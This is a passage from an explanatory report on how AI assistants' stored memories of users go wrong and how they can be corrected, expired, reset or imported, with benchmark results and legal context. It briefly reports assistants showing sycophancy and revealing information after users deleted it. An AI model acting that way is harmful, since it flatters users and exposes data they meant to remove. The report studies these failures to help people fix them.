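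Nobody has yet used the new model to train an assistant, so its effect on answers is unknown. Its two strongest features are the number of headings and the answer's length, neither of which relates to memory. People can judge only what they see, so they may prefer a short answer that lacks a warning. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 pairs of good and bad answers, where the good ones treated the user's profile as irrelevant. This reduced the difference between advantaged and disadvantaged profiles, but the models became somewhat worse at following instructions.

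| Remedy | Effect on misuse | Effect on useful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RP-Reasoner, compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Requests with every preference handled correctly rose from 7% to 24% | Slightly more relevant preferences ignored |
| Listing must-know facts first (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | Answers missing a critical fact fell from 68% to 44% | One extra model call |
| Grouping notes, with new headings where needed | Leakage fell by 8.8 points on average | Failure to use a helpful note fell from 23.3% to 20.7% |
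| Dropping notes below a similarity threshold | Leakage fell from 56.2% to 24.4% | Failure to use a helpful note rose from 23.3% to 71.3% |
| Filtering or compressing notes, in *OP-Bench* | Score rose by up to 20.0% | Score for recalling and using facts fell by up to 8.5% |
| Preference training (Gemma-2-2B) | 5.5-point advantage for privileged profiles became a 2.3-point disadvantage | Instruction following fell from 59.5% to 55.4% |

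The rows come from different tests, so the effect sizes are not comparable. The similarity threshold has the clearest drawback, since it removes useful notes almost as readily as harmful ones. Grouping is a reasonable first step because it takes little compute and shows no loss on its own benchmark. But neither grouping nor RP-Reasoner was tested on *Know* and *Act* by its developers, so it is unclear whether either would protect the user with the peanut allergy.

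Another remedy is to change how the notes are written. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's short notes with summaries that recorded both sides of the conversation. Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0 to 12.8 percent, while accuracy on a separate memory test rose from 73.6 to 75.7 percent. But their method had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they expect the summaries to get worse as a history grows.

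### Asking, or answering without the profile

All these methods try to make better use of the information the assistant already has. An assistant can also explore, by doing something that could reveal that a note is wrong. For example, it could follow the epsilon-greedy rule and ignore the note "prefers brief answers" in a random 5 percent of its answers. But a user who asks three questions a week would then wait almost seven weeks, on average, for her first full-length answer.

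A less wasteful approach is to give the short answer every time and offer the details below it. Suppose the assistant is 70 percent sure of its note that a user prefers brevity, and that users who do prefer it open the details 10 percent of the time, while others open them 50 percent of the time. If the user opens them in three of the first five answers, the probability that the note is right falls to 6 percent. If she never opens them, it rises to 98 percent. The offer adds one line for her to read. The short answer must still include the warnings, because she may not open the details.

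A clarifying question is more direct. Before giving the woman who once asked about diabetes a low-sugar cake recipe, the assistant could ask who the cake is for. An open question like this gives her a chance to mention her father, while "Shall I keep it low in sugar, as usual?" invites her to confirm the assistant's stored profile of her.

An assistant that can ask questions still needs judgment, though. In the coffee example, the user's remaining credit already determines the right answer, so asking her would only annoy her. Humans in the RPEval study correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86 percent of the time without asking anyone. Asking is worthwhile when the request fits several intentions and the right answer differs between them.

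Current benchmarks don't consistently reward an assistant for offering both a personal and a general option. Lu and colleagues left out any pair in which an answer did this, such as by suggesting one choice if the user is alone and another if she has company. On questions about values, Cahyono instead counted it as a fault if the model chose for the user without setting out the alternatives. Both rules suit their own questions, but an assistant tuned to commit to one answer would lose an easy way to check its profile of the user.

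There is little direct evidence on clarifying questions about stored notes, and most of it comes from what users say they want. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one participant said that using a memory would be more acceptable if the assistant asked first. Another cared more about being able to mark memories as wrong or outdated, and did not mention confirmation before each use. When a participant wanted an iced drink on a hot day, the companion reminded them to avoid cold things because of a stored preference. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends checking relevance and the user's permission before retrieving a memory, and testing whether later conversations stop repeating outdated assumptions.

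A provider could test the value of such questions by randomly splitting new users into two halves. The first time a note based on a single remark becomes relevant, the assistant would ask users in one half about it and use it without asking for the other half. After ten conversations, the provider would show all users their notes and ask which ones are wrong. It should also count how many people ignored the question or left the conversation, since a question that drives users away would correct few profiles.

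## Correcting, expiring and resetting a profile

A user who finds a wrong note has to decide how much else to remove with it. Suppose the woman who once asked about breakfasts for her diabetic father finds "has diabetes" in her assistant's memory. Since then, the assistant has given her low-sugar recipes and, from those chats, stored "prefers low-sugar recipes". Deleting the first note leaves the second in place. The table lists the possible repairs, roughly from least to most demanding.

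| Repair | Evidence lost | What happens to related inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one item | Only the wrong claim | They remain unless the system traces them |
| Let the item expire | The item, whether true or false | They remain if their own time limits run later |
| Ask the user to confirm it | None | They remain until the system checks them against the answer |
| Exclude a session | Everything true that the user revealed in it | They remain if the system stores notes separately from chats |
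| Reset everything | The whole profile | They disappear, but can form again from chats that survive |

### Why deleting the original is not enough

A model wrote most of the text in an assistant's memory. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes one run in which a memory system produced 967 notes from 2,795 turns of conversation. A note can paraphrase a message or carry over a detail from an older summary, and the system may not record the source. The paper also found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0, a commercial memory system, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

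In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant could still reveal information after the message containing it was deleted. They gave the assistant a made-up code, copied the conversation into a summary and deleted the original message. When asked for the code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, returned it exactly in 68 percent of 200 cases, and in 64 percent of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of code. Matched copies that had never been given the code never produced it.

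The summaries repeated the messages word for word, so these rates don't measure how often commercial assistants leave such copies behind. In a second experiment, no complete copy of the code survived, but its three parts did, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models rebuilt the code in 62 to 99 percent of cases. In the same way, an assistant could infer from "avoids sugar" and "asked about glucose monitors" that the woman has diabetes, even after she searches its memory for that word and deletes every match.

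Deleting every summary that drew on the message and rebuilding those summaries from the remaining messages reduced recovery to zero. This requires a complete record of which notes came from which messages, and little research covers how to do it in practice. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that work on making systems forget mostly concerns a model's trained parameters and rarely the notes that an assistant derives from other notes.

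Deletion can fail even within one chat. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), two of the assistant's later replies still reveal a user's location after her own messages about it are deleted.

### Whether models notice that a note is out of date

A note can also be right when the assistant stores it and wrong a year later. Users seldom announce such changes. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without contradicting it. In one, a user says he cycles to work every day and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The researchers hid each pair of remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation and asked three kinds of question:

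- *Recognition.* Does the user still cycle to work?
- *False premise.* Since the user rides every day, can you draw up a maintenance plan for the bike?
- *Action.* Can you suggest a commuting plan for this week?

In half the scenarios, both remarks concerned the same attribute, such as the user's home city. In the other half, a change in one attribute affected another, as with the leg and the commute. The table averages the two halves. The last three rows all use GPT-4o-mini. The full history was too long for that model on its own, so the researchers removed some of the unrelated conversation.

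| System | Recognition | False premise | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shortened history | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| With the memory system LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| With CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

The newest models here are from March 2026, so current ones may do better. The differences between columns matter more than the totals. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized that a fact was outdated when asked about it directly, but mostly accepted the same fact when a question assumed it was true. Asking an assistant whether a fact is still true is therefore a poor test of whether it will act on that fact.

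LightMem found the newer remark for 77.5 percent of the recognition and false-premise questions, so retrieval was mostly not the problem. Even when it found the remark, it answered the false-premise question wrong 99 percent of the time. The failure came earlier, when the system stored the new remark. The old one was among the three closest entries in 60.5 percent of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3 percent of those old entries as needing an update. It therefore revised the old note in about 2 percent of all cases.

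CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, makes this decision when new information arrives. It looks for older notes that the change might affect, including notes on other subjects, and keeps, replaces or retires each one. If it can't determine what is now true, it marks the matter as unknown. This helped most with false premises. On ordinary tasks, CUPMEM did much better than the small model it was built on but still much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

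Chao and colleagues expect some rather bold updates. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later mentions relentless dry heat and a scorpion in their boot, and the assistant is expected to conclude that they have left Portland. They could be on holiday, so an assistant that changed their address would be making the kind of over-inference described earlier. It would also be better to suspend the cyclist's note than to delete it, because he will probably ride again when his leg heals.

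### Expiry dates and questions

An expiry date requires no such reasoning. The right date depends on how quickly a kind of fact changes. In the earlier diabetes calculation, if the subject would come up once more, asking was better than treating a note as fact unless the note was at least 90 percent likely to be right. If 10 percent of users move each year, a saved home address falls to 90 percent after one year. A note about a current project falls to 90 percent in under five days if half of users finish such projects within a month, while a note about an allergy that 1 percent of people outgrow each year takes more than ten years.

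Expiry does little to fix a note that was wrong from the start, because the system keeps using the note until it expires. If each use also renews the note, it may never expire. For example, a mistaken note that a user has diabetes would be renewed each time it led the system to suggest a low-sugar recipe. The expiry period should restart only when the user volunteers new evidence.

Asking the user to confirm a note loses no evidence, but few users will want to review a hundred notes. A system could start with the notes that have the highest expected harm, which is the number of expected uses times the chance that the note is wrong times the harm of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer does 2 units of harm, as before, a note that is 90 percent certain and will be used ten times has an expected harm of 2. A note that is 40 percent certain and will be used once has an expected harm of 1.2, so the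 system should ask about the more certain note first.

### What the assistants' controls delete

All three assistants discussed earlier let users view and edit at least a summary of what the assistant stores, and have chats that create no memories. They differ in what happens when a user deletes an ordinary chat.

| Assistant | After the user deletes a chat | Broader controls |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A separate saved memory made from it can remain | Delete remembered information and turn memory off |
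| Claude | Memories made from it remain | Pause memory, or reset it permanently |
| Gemini | Google says Gemini stops using it for personalization | Turn memory off, or change when chats delete themselves |

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves its source in place. To remove the information fully, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat and any copies in files or connected apps. The memory summary doesn't show everything ChatGPT can draw on, so information missing from it may still be available to ChatGPT.

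Claude's older memory system removed deleted conversations from its summary. Anthropic says the current system keeps related memories when a conversation expires or the user deletes it. A conclusion can therefore remain after the evidence for it is gone. Without the chat about breakfasts, neither the woman nor Claude can look up why a note about diabetes exists, although she can still delete the note.

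According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google deletes chats after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or never. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years but separates them from the user's account. Changes to a connected app, such as deleting an email, may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

Excluding a session from a profile works best if the user does it before the session starts. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, Grush (2026) describes running a pretend stock portfolio with a chatbot after telling it that this was just for fun. Almost six months later, when he was planning real investments, the chatbot told him how much one of the fake holdings had gained. He recommends a private chat for such experiments. Deleting the session afterwards is less precise because it could also remove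 useful information, such as his real savings goal if he had mentioned it there.

A full reset can also be undone. OpenAI's "Delete and turn off memory" option does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. If the misleading chats are still there, ChatGPT could make the same mistake again.

### Whether feed controls work

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested YouTube's feedback buttons with more than 22,000 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension whose button sent YouTube one of four signals or, in a control group, no signal. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 percent, "Dislike" 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent.

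The test-account studies described earlier reported better results for "Not interested" on both YouTube and TikTok. The methods may explain much of the difference, because test accounts reject every video on a topic, while a volunteer may press the button once and then watch something similar. The buttons therefore seem to work for persistent users, but a single press will often not be enough.

TikTok introduced a stronger control in 2023. Its "Refresh your For You feed" option, under content preferences in the settings, treats the user as new, according to Gizmodo's *You can completely reset your TikTok For You feed* (2023). The Mozilla Foundation quotes a man named Salvatore who disagreed, saying that the refresh deletes no data and that old interests can return after a while. Neither source includes a test, but researchers could run one by comparing a refreshed account with a new one,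 as suggested earlier for relapses on TikTok.

In late 2024, Instagram began testing a reset that clears the recommendations in Explore, Reels and the main feed. The app also invites users to review the accounts they follow. That review matters because, in the experiment on X described earlier, the effect of the algorithmic feed seemed to persist partly through the accounts people had followed.

### Taking a profile to another service

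A user can also leave a service, and may now be able to take the old profile along. Google announced in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) on March 26, 2026 that Gemini could import memories from other assistants. The user copies a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, which writes a summary of what it has stored. The user then pastes that summary into Gemini. Users can also upload a ZIP file of their old chats. The launch excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but Google extended the feature to the UK on April 29, according to PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users*.

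Claude has a similar import feature, which Anthropic calls experimental. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* includes a prompt that users give their old assistant to get a list of every stored memory and anything it has learned from past conversations. The list should use the user's own words where possible and give a date for each entry, but it doesn't have to include the evidence for an entry or how certain it is. Claude then extracts the key information again, so each note is rewritten once more.

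Like merging notes within one service, this can turn a guess into a stated fact. If the old assistant's summary shortens "may have diabetes" to "has diabetes" and the woman pastes it in without reading it closely, the new service receives the claim in her own message, which looks like the most reliable kind of evidence. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) similarly observes that the sample text in Google's demonstration is presented as a synthesis of one person's memories, but nobody wrote it, and it reflects a system's interpretation of what the person meant.

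Importing the full chats preserves more of the evidence, including any later remark about her father, but it also copies the low-sugar recipes that the mistake produced. Making a correction in the old service afterwards does not change the copy in the new one.

Starting from nothing avoids all this, but the user has to explain herself again. Let $w$ be the share of imported notes that are wrong, $b$ the benefit of a correct note each time it matters and $h$ the harm of a wrong one. Let $R$ be the number of occasions before the new service would have learned a correct fact anyway, and $L$ the number before someone notices a wrong one. Importing is better than starting again if

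$$w<\frac{bR}{bR+hL}.$$

With $b=1$, $h=2$, $R=5$ and $L=20$, importing is worthwhile only if fewer than 11 percent of the notes are wrong. If the user reads the notes first and catches most errors within two occasions, the threshold rises to 56 percent. The models that Sun and colleagues tested got at most 4.6 percent of their direct inferences wrong, but a profile built over hundreds of chats may contain more errors. A sensible compromise is to import instructions and plain facts, such as an allergy, and leave out personality, health and anything the user doesn't remember saying.

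### What European law provides

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Under Article 16, users can have inaccurate data about themselves corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement. The woman could ask a company to add that she was asking for her father. Under other articles, she can also see her data, have it erased on certain grounds, and have its use restricted while the company checks a disputed fact. The company normally has one month to respond. For Gemini, Google accepts correction requests through its Help Centre or a menu below each answer.

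The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each feed or other recommender system that isn't based on profiling. The European Commission designates platforms as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Users can therefore avoid a bad profile without correcting it. The Act doesn't require the platform to delete the profile when a user chooses that version, so the old recommendations may return if she switches back.

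The law is less clear about inferred traits than about recorded facts. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data, and that their accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data were collected. A record that a user has diabetes is false if she doesn't have it. But a service's estimate of a 60 percent chance that she likes fishing may be reasonable given her clicks, even if she hates fishing. The GDPR gives no rule for showing that such an estimate is inaccurate, and no technical method for finding everything a system derived from it.

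The right to take data elsewhere also covers less than the new import tools do, because it applies to data the user provided, and regulators' guidance excludes traits that a company inferred. California's privacy law goes further in one respect. As Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, it expressly treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, which consumers have a right to correct.

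### Repairing one wrong inference

Suppose the woman uses ChatGPT, and its memory contains "has diabetes" and "prefers low-sugar recipes". Her history contains the original question about breakfasts and three later chats with low-sugar recipes.

1. *Measure the effect.* She asks for a birthday cake recipe in ten temporary chats that use her memory and ten that don't. Say eight of the first ten recipes are low in sugar and none of the others are. Temporary chats create no memories, so the test doesn't add to the problem.
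2. *Correct the note.* She changes it to "does not have diabetes; asked about it for her father". Deleting the note would leave nothing to stop ChatGPT from drawing the same conclusion from the old chats.
3. *Remove what followed from it.* She deletes "prefers low-sugar recipes" and looks for other notes about blood sugar or diet. "Is vegetarian" stays, because she said so herself.
4. *Deal with the chats.* She deletes the three recipe chats, which otherwise look like evidence of her tastes. If she doesn't want her father's illness on record either, she has to delete the original chat and the corrected note as well.
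5. *Test again.* After giving the changes time to take effect, she opens new temporary chats that use her memory.

The three kinds of question from *STALE* make a good test. She can ask whether she has diabetes, ask which cake suits her "since I have diabetes", and ask for a birthday cake without mentioning diabetes. The second question is a useful test only if she corrected the note. If she deleted everything, ChatGPT has no record that contradicts her and should accept what she tells it.

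An answer can mention diabetes and still pass. Under the scoring rules in *PACMI* (2026), an answer fails if it relies on the outdated memory as if it were current, but not if it rejects the memory or mentions it only as a contrast. "You once asked about this for your father" would pass. She also needs to read the whole answer. In one test by Saleh and colleagues, a model's replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases, but the automatic scorer recorded no leaks because the replies were in the wrong format.

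One ordinary cake recipe is weak evidence that the correction worked. If the old inference still affected one answer in five, she would get ten ordinary recipes in a row 11 percent of the time, and she would need fourteen in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent. She should repeat the test after her next few conversations about food, since new notes could restore the mistake. If low-sugar recipes come back, the most likely causes are an archived chat, a file in her library or a connected app such as Gmail.
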